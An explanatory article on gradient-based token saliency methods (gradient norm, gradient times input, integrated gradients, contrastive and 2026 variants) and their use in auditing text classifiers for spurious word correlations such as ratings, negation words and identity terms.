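# Gradient-based token saliency for text classifiers, and its use in detecting spurious word correlations

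## Text classifiers and the word shortcuts they learn

Gradient-based token saliency is a method for finding which words a text classifier relies on. A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into categories, such as favourable and unfavourable film reviews, or toxic and harmless comments. For a given text, the method assigns each word, or piece of a word, a score for how sensitive the classifier's output is to it. Researchers use these scores to look for words that affect the classification but shouldn't, such as a director's name in a film review. A score for one word in one text is weak evidence, so auditors gather scores over many texts into ranked word lists or word clouds, then test the words that stand out.

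### How a text classifier works

A classifier first splits the text into tokens, which are either whole words or pieces of words. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and that much of this research uses, keeps common words whole and splits rarer ones. The model then looks up an embedding for each token, a vector of several hundred numbers that represents the token at the model's input. Further layers combine these vectors, so "good" can have a different effect after "not" than after "very". The last layer produces one raw score per class, called a logit, and the classifier outputs the class with the highest score (Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues, 2021, *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces*).

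To turn logits into probabilities, the model raises $e$ to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_k$ is the logit for class $k$. A review with logits of 2 for "positive" and −1 for "negative" gets a probability of about 95% for "positive".

The model learns its parameters from labelled examples, which are texts that people have already assigned to the right class. A common set-up, used in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues, 2021), places one linear layer on top of BERT and adjusts the model to minimise the cross-entropy loss. That loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct class. In the example above, it is 0.05 if the review is positive and 3.05 if it is negative. This procedure does not distinguish a good reason for a label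 from a pattern that merely happens to occur with it, because either can lower the loss.

The gradient of a quantity that depends on many numbers is a list of slopes, one for each number. Each slope is the rate at which the quantity rises when that number increases slightly and the others stay fixed. If a logit has a slope of 3 with respect to some number, raising that number by 0.01 raises the logit by about 0.03. Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights to determine which way to adjust each weight. Saliency methods leave the weights unchanged and use the gradient of the output with respect to the token embeddings. A steep slope means that a small change to a token's embedding would change the output a lot. The slopes hold only close to the actual text, so they may not predict the effect of deleting a word, which is a large change.

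### Correlations in the data, shortcuts in the model

A spurious correlation is a link between a word and a label that holds in the data even though the word is not a reason for the label. Pezeshkpour and colleagues describe it as a correlation between a feature and a label that appears in the training data but would not appear in an ideal sample of the task. Kuleshov and colleagues argue that when the vocabulary is very large and the number of texts is limited, many tokens will correlate with a label by chance. Other spurious correlations come from the way people produced the data. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) gives the example of negation words, which correlate with contradiction in sentences that crowd workers wrote for a dataset but not in text written under more natural conditions.

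A shortcut is a decision rule that a model has learned from a spurious correlation. The correlation exists in the data whether or not a model is trained on it. Wang, Sridhar and colleagues (2022) use the two terms interchangeably in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, but the difference matters for an audit because models don't learn every correlation in their training data.

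Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) tested this directly in *UNMASK*. They took ten surface patterns that correlate with labels in MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs, and had a language model rewrite examples to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label. They counted a pattern as used if removing it reliably lowered the classifier's probability for the associated label. BERT used nine of the ten patterns, and RoBERTa, a later model of similar design trained on the same data, used six. Neither model used the pattern of "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, although the odds of the associated label were ten times higher when it was present (an odds ratio of 10.01). The rewrites sometimes removed several patterns at once, so the measured effects are upper bounds and the counts of nine and six may be slightly too high. If anything, this makes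 the null result for the strongly correlated pattern more convincing.

Corpus counts alone cannot show which words a model uses as shortcuts. BERT and RoBERTa learned different shortcuts from data with identical counts. One popular count-based measure is pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of how much more often a word and a class occur together than they would by chance. Pezeshkpour and colleagues object that analysts compute it without using the model. It is a reasonable way to find possible shortcuts, but it cannot confirm that the model uses them.

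Filippova and Ebert (2022), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, name three word shortcuts that come up again and again in this research.

- Film reviewers often write a score such as "7 out of 10" into the text, and a sentiment classifier can go by the score and ignore the prose. When Pezeshkpour and colleagues changed the rating in 100 reviews to the opposite extreme, 38% of the predictions flipped, against 9% when they merely deleted it.
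- In natural language inference, a system reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found that "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" in the hypothesis strongly indicate contradiction, probably because crowd workers found negation a quick way to write one.
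- Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, studied toxicity classifiers trained on Wikipedia discussion comments, where "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of comments overall. Early versions gave the sentence "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score.

The toxicity problem has persisted. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) compares two versions of Perspective API, a public service for scoring comments, and reports that bias around identity words was smaller in the sixth version but still present. *SLAyiNG* (2025) is a dataset of harmless examples of queer slang. The classifier HateBERT marked 31.16% of them as toxic, and a classifier from the content filter for the Dolma text corpus marked 7.81%. Reclaimed slurs received the highest scores, but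 drag slang such as "throw shade" could score just as high.

### Which correlations count as spurious

*CausalSent* (2025) reports that the word "love" is associated with an 18.4% higher chance of a positive label in the IMDB film reviews, a standard dataset. Researchers disagree about whether that link is spurious, and the answer affects what an audit should flag.

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) take the strictest view, arguing that every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious in a task that requires understanding language. They call a task a competency problem if $p(y \mid x_i)$ is uniform for every feature $x_i$, so that with two classes, both labels are equally likely given that a word occurs. Their example is "amazing". Most film reviews that contain it are positive, but a competent reader knows that the word can follow "not" or be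 sarcastic, and wouldn't decide on that word alone. On this view, the correlation reflects how often reviewers use the word in a certain way, and has little to do with understanding what they wrote.

They also model how such correlations arise. Imagine someone who draws reviews from a perfectly balanced source but rejects each negative review containing "amazing" with probability $r$. For every positive review with the word that gets through, $1 - r$ negative ones do, so the share of positives among them is

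$$\frac{1}{1 + (1 - r)} = \frac{1}{2 - r}$$

That is one half when $r$ is 0 and two thirds when $r$ is 0.5. Collecting more data the same way doesn't help. The share stays where it is, and a larger sample only makes the deviation easier to detect. Their test for it is

$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1 - p_0)/n}}$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the observed share of the label among the word's $n$ occurrences and $p_0$ is the share expected without bias. When Gardner and colleagues ran this over the 28,000 words of SNLI, an inference dataset, they found a very large number of significant deviations, including words as colourless as "for" and "to".

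Models learn some of these word-label correlations. Gardner and colleagues fed single words to a classifier trained on SNLI. On average, it assigned entailment a probability 14.7 percentage points higher for the 50 words most associated with entailment than for the 50 least associated. The gap was only 2.2 points for a different model trained on a much smaller dataset. They acknowledge that one-word inputs are very unnatural and that a model may treat the same words differently in a sentence.

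Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that a word can be informative and still harmless. Suppose reviewers in some collection like pizza, so that both "pizza" and "amazing" in "the pizza was amazing" correlate with positive labels. The review stays positive if "pizza" is changed to "movie", but not if "amazing" is changed to "greasy". The true label is therefore invariant to "pizza" but depends on "amazing". The strict definition does not capture this difference because it is based only on correlations.

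Eisenstein makes the point precise with a toy grammar whose sentences consist of a food, a verb phrase that may be negated, and an adjective. For all three parts to be uninformative about sentiment, pizza and sushi must receive equal praise, and negated verb phrases must make up exactly half of the positive sentences and half of the negative ones. Real text will hardly ever meet such conditions, and the number of conditions grows with the grammar. Even in the balanced case, the label depends on the adjective and the negation. Eisenstein would therefore target words that are informative about the label even though the label is invariant to them. For example, changing the actors' names in a film review should not change its sentiment, even though famous names may well correlate with praise.

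A classifier that responds to "amazing" but overlooks the "not" in front of it is faulty, even though "amazing" is a good clue. In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) describe such cases with two probabilities. A word's probability of necessity is the chance that the true label would change if another word that fits the context replaced it. Its probability of sufficiency is the chance that putting it into a text with a different label would produce the label in question. "Spielberg" in a film review is low on both, and a model should ignore it. "Not" in an inference task is high on necessity and low on sufficiency, so a model has to use it, but only together with its context. The paper defines spuriousness as one minus the probability of sufficiency, so both words count as spurious even though a model should treat them differently.

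Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, give another reason to doubt that removing single-word correlations would be enough. Suppose a training set has four texts, with "very good" and "not bad" labelled positive and "very bad" and "not good" labelled negative. Every word occurs once with each label, so the data pass the strict test. A model can still memorise that "very good" is positive and then get "not very good" wrong. Balancing all word combinations as well would prevent this, but would leave the model nothing to learn.

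An audit should flag "Spielberg" on any of these definitions. Wang and colleagues describe a review that praises Spielberg in general but complains about this particular film. The classifier calls it positive, and replacing "Spielberg" with "Lee" turns the prediction negative. Whether to flag "amazing" depends on the classifier's purpose. If the classifier is meant to show that it understands language, the strict view applies and the word is suspect. If it only has to sort film reviews correctly, even Gardner and colleagues grant that using the word is helpful. The auditor should then expect "amazing" near the top of the list, and flag it only if predictions stay positive when the context reverses its meaning. This second policy is better for most practical audits, because a large part of the vocabulary would be flagged under the strict view. It has to be applied by someone who knows the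 task, because no statistic can show that a director's name is irrelevant. Even the numeric rating is a shortcut only if we assume that the classifier ought to infer sentiment from the prose.

### Why a high test score does not settle the matter

Developers usually test a classifier on texts held back from training. Those texts tend to come from the same source as the training texts and contain the same correlations, so a shortcut also raises the test score. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses of SNLI without the premises, even though the task is to judge how the two relate. It still got 67% right, compared with 34% for always guessing the most common label. They then split the test set into the examples this classifier got right ("easy") and the rest ("hard"). The best of three models trained on both premises and hypotheses scored 86.5% overall, with 93.4%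 on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones.

The toxicity classifiers of Dixon and colleagues show even more clearly that a general test set can fail to reveal the benefit of reducing a bias. The researchers measured performance by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The biased model reached 0.960 on the general test set. After they added 4,620 harmless texts to the training data to offset the skew in identity terms, the new model reached 0.959. On made-up sentences containing identity terms, the AUC rose from 0.952 to 0.960.

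A text classifier can be accurate on average and still fail often on some groups of texts. Ravuru and Srivastava trained a BERT classifier on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments, and it was right 92.6% of the time on average. They also measured its accuracy on 16 groups, which were the toxic and the harmless comments mentioning each of eight demographic identities. Its accuracy on the worst group was 59.0%.

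### Faithful and plausible explanations

If neither corpus counts nor test scores show what a model uses, someone has to examine the model itself, and saliency scores are one way to do that. They explain a prediction, and an explanation can be good in two different senses: faithful, meaning it reflects what the model uses, and plausible, meaning it looks sensible to a person.

Suppose a classifier labels a review positive and the explanation highlights "amazing" and "moving". Most readers would be satisfied, but if the model had relied on the "9/10" in the last line, the explanation would be plausible and wrong. An explanation that highlights a stray punctuation mark seems much less plausible but may be correct. Auditors have particular reason to distrust plausibility, because they are looking for predictions that rest on grounds no sensible person would accept.

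A saliency method may not faithfully show how much each token mattered to the classifier. In one film review that Filippova and Ebert show, one of four saliency methods ranks the token "eastwood" highest, another ranks it lowest, and two put it in the middle. They can't all be right, and examining the highlighted review more closely won't show which one is.

### The steps of an audit

1. Compute a saliency score for every token in each text.
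2. Choose the scoring method by planting a known shortcut in training data and checking which method finds it.
3. Check the scores for the known ways in which they mislead.
4. Combine the scores from many texts into a ranked word list or a word cloud.
5. Compare the clouds across classes, and between right and wrong predictions.
6. Test each suspect word by changing it and watching the prediction.
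7. Look by other means for shortcuts that no list of salient words can show.

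## Computing a saliency score for each token

To score the tokens of a text, an auditor runs the classifier once and then makes one backward pass through its layers. This pass produces a gradient vector for each token, and a short formula reduces each vector to a single number. Researchers use several formulas, which can give conflicting results even for a three-word text.

### The procedure

1. Split the text into tokens with the classifier's own tokeniser. If it breaks a rare name into three pieces, each piece will get its own score.
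2. Look up the embedding of each token. Call these vectors $x_1, \dots, x_n$, each with $d$ components.
3. Run the model on the embeddings and store the intermediate results of every layer.
4. Choose one number from the output to explain. This is the scalar, written $f$ below. The usual choice is the logit of the predicted class.
5. Backpropagate from $f$ to the embeddings. Backpropagation applies the chain rule of calculus one layer at a time, starting at the output. It gives a vector $g_i = \partial f / \partial x_i$ for each token, with one slope per component of the embedding.
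6. Reduce each $g_i$ to one number, the saliency score $s_i$.

The gradients stop at the embeddings because embeddings are continuous and the choice of a word is not. For example, one can raise a single component of the embedding of "slow" by 0.01 and measure the effect on the classifier's output.

The main advantage of this procedure is speed. A single backward pass covers all the tokens, whereas deleting them one at a time and observing the output takes 200 extra runs for a 200-token review. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) timed a backward pass on a language model, with weight gradients switched off, at 0.027 seconds, compared with 0.069 seconds for the forward pass.

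### From images to text

The method began with photographs, when Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, tried to find which pixels made an image classifier choose one of its 1,000 classes. They reasoned that if the class score were a linear function of the image, $S(I) = w \cdot I + b$, the size of each weight in $w$ would give the importance of its pixel. A deep network is highly nonlinear, but a linear function approximates it close to a given image (a first-order Taylor expansion), and the weights of that function are the gradient. A small change to a pixel with a large gradient changes the score a lot. For colour images, they scored each pixel by the largest absolute gradient among its colour channels.

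Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas (2014) applied the idea to text in *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents*, using it to find the key sentences of film reviews. They needed one slope per word, but backpropagation gave them a vector for each word. They therefore wrote each word as a vector with one entry per dictionary word, with a 1 at the word's own place and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying the embedding matrix by this vector gives the word's embedding. By the chain rule, the slope for the entry that holds the 1 is the dot product of $g_i$ with the embedding $x_i$. Later papers call this quantity gradient times input, although Denil and colleagues used only its absolute value.

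A separate, simpler classifier labeled 82.84% of reviews correctly when given only the highest-scoring fifth of the sentences, 83.04% when given the full text, and 73.20% when given a random fifth. The selected sentences therefore carried nearly all the evidence about sentiment. Because this test used a different classifier, it is weaker evidence that the original network had relied on those sentences.

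Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, plotted the absolute slope for each embedding component separately in a heat map, with a row for each word. They compared three recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time. For "I hate the movie", all three maps were brightest at "hate". For "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", the simplest network had high scores only in the second clause, yet it correctly classified the sentence as very negative. It confidently classified "though the plot is interesting" alone as positive, so the first clause must have determined the full sentence's classification despite its low scores. Li and colleagues concluded that first derivatives are only a rough guide to what each word contributes and may not suffice for highly non-linear models.

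### Formulas for reducing the gradient to one number

The **gradient norm** is the length of the gradient vector:

$$s_i = \lVert g_i \rVert_2 = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{d} g_{ik}^2}$$

Some papers instead sum the absolute values of the components, which gives the L1 norm. Neither norm can be negative, so neither can distinguish a word that supports the predicted class from one that counts against it.

The **mean gradient** is the average of the components:

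$$s_i = \frac{1}{d} \sum_{k=1}^{d} g_{ik}$$

Averaging the components of a token's gradient gives a signed score, but positive and negative components can cancel. For example, a gradient of (5, −5) has a mean of zero, even though the output is very sensitive to the token.

**Gradient times input** is the dot product of the gradient with the token's embedding:

$$s_i = g_i \cdot x_i = \sum_{k=1}^{d} g_{ik}\, x_{ik}$$

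A token's gradient-times-input score equals the rate at which the output rises as the token's whole embedding is scaled up from its actual size. A positive score means the token raises the output, and a negative score means the token lowers it.

**Integrated gradients** comes from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. It requires a baseline $x'$, which is an input that stands for the absence of information. For text they suggest a vector of zeros in place of each embedding. The method averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the actual text and multiplies it by the distance covered:

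$$s_i = (x_i - x'_i) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_{x_i} f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)\, d\alpha$$

Here $x$ stands for all the embeddings of the text together, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the text. The original definition gives a separate score for every component. Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *GRAINS*, add these up to get one signed score per token, and the dot product above does the same. A computer replaces the integral with an average over $m$ evenly spaced points:

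$$s_i \approx (x_i - x'_i) \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_{x_i} f\Big(x' + \frac{k}{m}(x - x')\Big)$$

With a zero baseline and $m = 1$, the integrated gradients approximation equals gradient times input. Sundararajan and colleagues report that integrated gradients usually takes 20 to 300 gradient computations, so it requires far more computation than the other formulas.

Each formula can be implemented in several ways. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, by Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, compared six versions of the plain gradient, two of gradient times input and eight of integrated gradients. The versions differed in the norm, the baseline, the number of steps and the scalar. The term "gradient saliency" therefore doesn't fully specify how a paper's scores were computed unless the paper also gives these details.

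### A worked example

Consider an invented classifier whose embeddings have only two components. It adds up the embeddings of a text and takes the dot product with the weights $w = (2, -1)$:

$$z = w \cdot (x_1 + x_2 + x_3)$$

Suppose a classifier takes the text "slow plot Spielberg" and outputs a logit $z$, where a value above zero means a positive review. Since $z$ is a weighted sum of the token embeddings, with the same weight vector $w$ applied to each, its gradient with respect to each embedding is $w$.

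| Token | Embedding | Gradient | Gradient norm | Mean gradient | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| slow | (−1, 1) | (2, −1) | 2.24 | 0.5 | −3 |
| plot | (0.5, 0.5) | (2, −1) | 2.24 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Spielberg | (1.5, 0) | (2, −1) | 2.24 | 0.5 | 3 |

For "slow", gradient times input is 2 × (−1) + (−1) × 1 = −3. The three products add up to the logit, 0.5, which gives a probability of $1/(1 + e^{-0.5}) = 0.62$ for "positive". Without "Spielberg", the logit is −2.5 and the probability falls to 0.08, so the name alone changes the prediction from negative to positive. Gradient times input shows this effect, but the gradient norm is the same for all three words, so the auditor cannot use it to single out the name.

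Unlike the other formula, the gradient norm measures sensitivity. Liu and colleagues prove that it gives the largest change in the output that a small shift of fixed length in the token's embedding could cause. In the example, moving any of the three embeddings by 0.1 in the direction of $w$ raises the logit by 0.224, regardless of the word. The calculation does not use the token's own embedding directly.

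Gradient times input measures how much a token's embedding contributes to the output. In this linear classifier the measurement is exact, so removing "Spielberg" lowers the logit by its score of 3. In a non-linear model it is an estimate that assumes the gradient stays constant between the actual embedding and zero.

The norms are equal here only because the classifier gives every token the same weight when it adds them up. A transformer such as BERT has attention layers, which combine tokens with unequal weights. Suppose the invented classifier gave "slow" a weight of 0.1, "plot" 0.2 and "Spielberg" 0.7 before adding. Each gradient would then be $w$ multiplied by the token's weight, and the norms would be 0.22, 0.45 and 1.57. In a real transformer, the attention weights themselves depend on the embeddings, and the layers that follow are non-linear, so the gradient at "good" can change when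 "not" appears in front of it. The norm therefore carries information about how the model treats each token in its context. Experiments with planted shortcuts can test whether norms or products are better at finding shortcuts.

The example also shows a weakness of the mean gradient, which is that its value depends on the arbitrary signs of the embedding components. Suppose we reverse the sign of the second component in every embedding and in $w$, which becomes (2, 1). Every text gets the same logit as before, so the classifier behaves the same. The gradient norm and gradient times input also stay the same, but the mean gradient rises from 0.5 to 1.5.

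With a zero baseline, integrated gradients gives the same scores as gradient times input in this example, because the slope is the same everywhere along the path. Other baselines can give different scores. For BERT, some researchers use the embedding of the special token that stands for a hidden word. If that embedding were (0.5, 0), the scores would be −4 for "slow", −0.5 for "plot" and 2 for "Spielberg". The score for "plot" changes sign, and both signs are correct, because "plot" raises the logit compared with a vector of zeros and lowers it compared with the hidden-word token. The sign of a score can therefore only be interpreted relative to a baseline, which is always zero for gradient times input.

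### When the output stops responding

Gradients can miss an important word altogether if the output has reached a ceiling. Suppose a classifier's output is

$$f = \min(1, a + b)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the strengths of two words that both point to the same class. If $a = b = 1$, the sum is 2 and the output stays at its maximum of 1. A slight change to either word leaves the sum well above 1, so both gradients are zero. The gradient norm and gradient times input are then zero too. Researchers call this saturation.

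Deleting one word doesn't change the output, because $\min(1, 1)$ is still 1. The output drops to 0 only when both are deleted, which shows that the words matter. A classifier could behave this way on a film review that names two admired directors, if either name is enough for a positive label.

Integrated gradients does find the two words. On the path from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$, the output rises until the halfway point and then stays flat. The slope for each word is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so it averages 0.5. Each word's value changes by 1 along the path, and multiplying that change by the average slope gives each word a score of 0.5.

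These scores add up to 1, which is the difference between the output for the text and the output for the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that this always holds if the integral is exact, and call the property completeness:

$$\sum_i s_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

By completeness, the scores should sum to the difference in outputs, so a large gap between the two means the auditor needs more steps. With five steps, the slope in the example is 1 at only two of the five points, so each word gets 0.4 and the total is 0.8 instead of 1. With 25 steps, the total is 0.96.

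Saturation can also hide the effect of a single word. Sundararajan and colleagues use the function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$ as an example. The output is 0 at the baseline $x = 0$ and 1 at $x = 2$, but the gradient at $x = 2$ is zero. Deleting the word would reveal its effect in such a case. They argue that any sound method should satisfy sensitivity, which requires a nonzero score for a feature if the input differs from the baseline only in that feature and the output also differs. Their other basic condition, implementation invariance, requires that two networks that compute the same function get the same scores. Integrated gradients meets both conditions, while plain gradients meet only implementation invariance.

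These conditions don't determine how to divide credit between words that interact. Take $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$ with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$. Integrated gradients from zero gives $x_1$ a score of 1 and $x_2$ a score of 0, even though setting $x_2$ to zero would lower the output from 1 to 0. A word can therefore score zero even when the output depends on it. The Shapley-Shubik method, from economics, averages over all the orders in which the inputs could be added and gives each input one half. Sundararajan and colleagues themselves say that preferring one result over the other is somewhat subjective.

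Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that integrated gradients is unique among methods of its type. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they repair the case with four new sets of conditions, each of which singles out integrated gradients within a class of methods. These proofs show that the scores obey certain rules, but an auditor still needs evidence that the scores identify the words a particular classifier uses. There is some reason to doubt that they do, because the method's path runs through blends of a text and a blank that correspond to no real text. Sundararajan and colleagues criticize Shapley-Shubik for evaluating a model on inputs unlike anything in its training data, and the same criticism applies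 to these blends.

### Which output to explain

Everything so far has taken a logit as the scalar, but some papers use the probability or the loss. For a binary classifier with a single logit, the effect of this choice is easy to work out. The probability of the positive class is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

and its derivative with respect to the logit is

$$\frac{dp}{dz} = \frac{e^{-z}}{(1 + e^{-z})^2} = p(1 - p)$$

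By the chain rule, the gradient of the probability with respect to each token's embedding is

$$\nabla_{x_i} p = p(1 - p)\, \nabla_{x_i} z$$

Switching from the logit to the probability multiplies every gradient norm, mean gradient and product in the text by the same positive factor, $p(1-p)$, so each measure still ranks the tokens in the same order. In the Spielberg example the factor is about 0.235, and the products become −0.71, 0.12 and 0.71. Integrated gradients may rank the tokens differently after the switch, because the probability, and therefore the factor, changes along the path.

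The same calculation works for the loss. Each scalar multiplies the logit's gradient by the following factor:

| Scalar | Factor | At $p = 0.62$ | At $p = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | $1$ | 1 | 1 |
| Probability of "positive" | $p(1-p)$ | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Loss, if the label is "positive" | $-(1-p)$ | −0.38 | −0.01 |
| Loss, if the label is "negative" | $p$ | 0.62 | 0.99 |

When the classifier is very confident, the gradients of its predicted probability are close to zero, even for words it relies on heavily. This doesn't affect how tokens compare within one text, but it gives confident predictions very little weight in an average over many texts.

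The loss has the same problem when the prediction is right. It also reverses the signs, because a word that supports the correct class lowers the loss, and it requires a correct label, which an auditor may not have for new texts. Denil and colleagues computed the loss with the opposite of the network's predicted label. For a confident positive prediction, this corresponds to the last row of the table, where the factor is close to 1, so their gradients did not vanish.

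The 2018 tutorial *Notes on Deep Learning for NLP* advises starting the backward pass from the prediction rather than the loss. Papers do not always make clear which was used. Li and colleagues, for example, define their saliency score as the derivative of the class score but describe their heat maps as derivatives of the loss.

Many classifiers have a separate logit for each class, including those with only two classes. The probability then depends on the difference between the logits:

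$$\nabla_{x_i} p_1 = p_1 p_2 \left(\nabla_{x_i} z_1 - \nabla_{x_i} z_2\right)$$

In this case, ranking tokens by probability gives the same order as ranking them by the difference between the two logits, but may give a different order from ranking them by either logit alone. Suppose the word "film" adds 3 to both the "positive" and "negative" logits. It looks important if the scalar is the "positive" logit, but it has no effect on the prediction.

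Simonyan and colleagues preferred a single logit because the probability of a class can also rise when the scores of the other classes fall. They were generating artificial images to depict one class by itself, and maximising the probability made the images less clear. An auditor, however, wants to know why a review was classified as positive and not negative, and a word that lowers the "negative" logit is part of the reason. The difference between the two logits is therefore the better default for a classifier with two outputs.

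### Generative language models as classifiers

A generative language model, such as GPT-2 or Llama, predicts the next token of a text, and it can also be used as a classifier. The user puts a review into a prompt that ends with a word such as "Sentiment:", and the model continues with "positive" or "negative". The model computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, usually tens of thousands. To compute saliency scores, the auditor uses the label token's logit as the scalar to differentiate and follows the same procedure as before.

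Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, found that such scores are often uninformative. They gave GPT-2 the words "Can you stop the dog from", and it predicted "barking". Gradient times input usually gives the highest score to the last token before the prediction, here "from". That token matters because it calls for a verb ending in "-ing", but it would matter just as much for "walking", so its score doesn't explain why the model predicted "barking".

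Their solution is to explain the difference between the predicted token, the target $y_t$, and a rival token, the foil $y_f$. The contrastive gradient is

$$g_i^* = \nabla_{x_i}\big(q(y_t \mid x) - q(y_f \mid x)\big)$$

where $q$ is the model's output for a token. Its norm is the contrastive gradient norm, for which Yin and Neubig use the L1 version, and $g_i^* \cdot x_i$ is contrastive gradient times input. With "crying" as the foil, "dog" stands out, since barking is typical of dogs. With "walking" as the foil, "stop" does, apparently because people are more likely to want to stop a dog from barking.

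To test the method, they used pairs of sentences that differ in one word, where only one sentence is grammatical. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for example, "teenagers" is the word that rules out "herself". They used grammatical rules to identify the decisive word in 12 types of sentence. For GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, a similar model, contrastive scores matched these rules better overall than ordinary scores, which didn't always do better than random numbers. The advantage tended to be larger when the decisive word was further from the prediction. The test assumes that the models use the word that grammar says they should, so it measures plausibility at least as much as faithfulness.

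In a sentiment task, the target is the label the model chose and the foil is the other label. An instruction to answer with one word may raise the logits for both "positive" and "negative", and subtracting the foil's logit from the target's removes that shared effect. The contrastive gradient-times-input score is the target's score minus the foil's score. Subtracting scores doesn't work for the gradient norm, so the auditor has to subtract the gradients and then take the norm of the difference.

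If the labels are longer than one token, log-probabilities can replace logits. Nguyen and colleagues apply integrated gradients to $\log P(y_{\text{pos}} \mid x) - \log P(y_{\text{neg}} \mid x)$, where $y_{\text{pos}}$ is a preferred answer and $y_{\text{neg}}$ a dispreferred one. For single-token answers, this equals the difference of the two logits, because both probabilities have the same denominator. To check the signs of the scores, they removed tokens from questions given to two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Removing the tokens with the most negative scores substantially increased the models' preference for $y_{\text{pos}}$, and removing those with the most positive scores reduced it. The signs were therefore informative even with only five integration steps.

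The tokens of the prompt also receive scores, including those in the instructions and any worked examples. In *Analyzing Chain-of-Thought Prompting in Large Language Models via Gradient-based Feature Attributions*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2023) studied GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on tasks that included 50 film review excerpts. Each prompt began with eight solved examples. In some prompts the examples gave only the answer, and in others they also included reasoning, which led the model to write out its own reasoning before it answered. To compare the two kinds of prompt, they scored every token of the prompt and everything the model wrote before its final answer.

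With the longer prompts, the average absolute score of the relevant words fell on every task and with every formula Wu and colleagues tried. They suggest that the extra tokens diluted the scores. On the film reviews, accuracy rose from 0.50 to 0.64 while these scores fell, so a lower score did not mean that the model had become worse at the task. An auditor who wants to compare scores across reviews should therefore keep the rest of the prompt the same. It also makes sense to inspect the scores of the solved examples, because a word in one of them may influence the label of every review.

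### Two methods from 2026

Jacobian Scopes, a method by Liu and colleagues, generalises the gradient norm. A language model computes a final vector $y$ just before its logits. The user chooses a direction $v$ in the same space, and the score of token $i$ is the norm of the gradient of $v \cdot y$ with respect to the token's embedding. If $v$ is the vector that the model uses to compute a label token's logit, the score is the ordinary gradient norm for that logit. Liu and colleagues call this version Semantic Scope. When they applied it to a small Llama model, the prediction that a person was "liberal" depended most on the word "Columbia", and the prediction "conservative" on "the South". An audit for spurious correlations is meant to find associations like these.

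Two other versions don't need a label token. Fisher Scope uses the direction in which a small change to $y$ most alters the probabilities of all possible next tokens. Temperature Scope uses the direction of $y$, and the length of $y$ controls how sharply the probabilities concentrate on a few tokens.

To test these methods, Liu and colleagues replaced the highest-scoring 5, 10 or 20% of tokens with zeros and measured how far the log-probability of the correct next token fell. They tested six models on predicting the last word of a passage and on translating from German. In 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task, their best version caused a significantly larger fall than the best of the established methods, which included gradient times input and integrated gradients. They did not test classification, and Fisher Scope's advantage may not carry over to it, because a word that changes all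 the probabilities may affect the wording of an answer without affecting the label.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, did include sentiment classification. Their method, Grad-ELLM, computes gradients inside the network's attention layers. At the position where the model is about to write its label, an attention layer outputs a weighted sum of vectors, one from each earlier token:

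$$o = \sum_i \lambda_i v_i$$

Here $v_i$ is the vector from token $i$ and $\lambda_i$ is its attention weight. Grad-ELLM backpropagates from the logit $l$ of the label token to $o$, which gives a slope $w_c = \partial l / \partial o_c$ for each component $c$. The score of the token in that layer is

$$H_i = \max\Big(0, \sum_c w_c\, \lambda_i\, v_{ic}\Big)$$

The sum is again gradient times input, but it uses the token's contribution to the attention layer instead of its embedding. The method then combines the scores from several layers. Two changes make the scores a less exact measure of each token's contribution. Huang and Chan replace the actual attention weights with a smoother version, because the actual weights tend to concentrate on very few tokens. They also set negative scores to zero, so the method can't show which words counted against the label.

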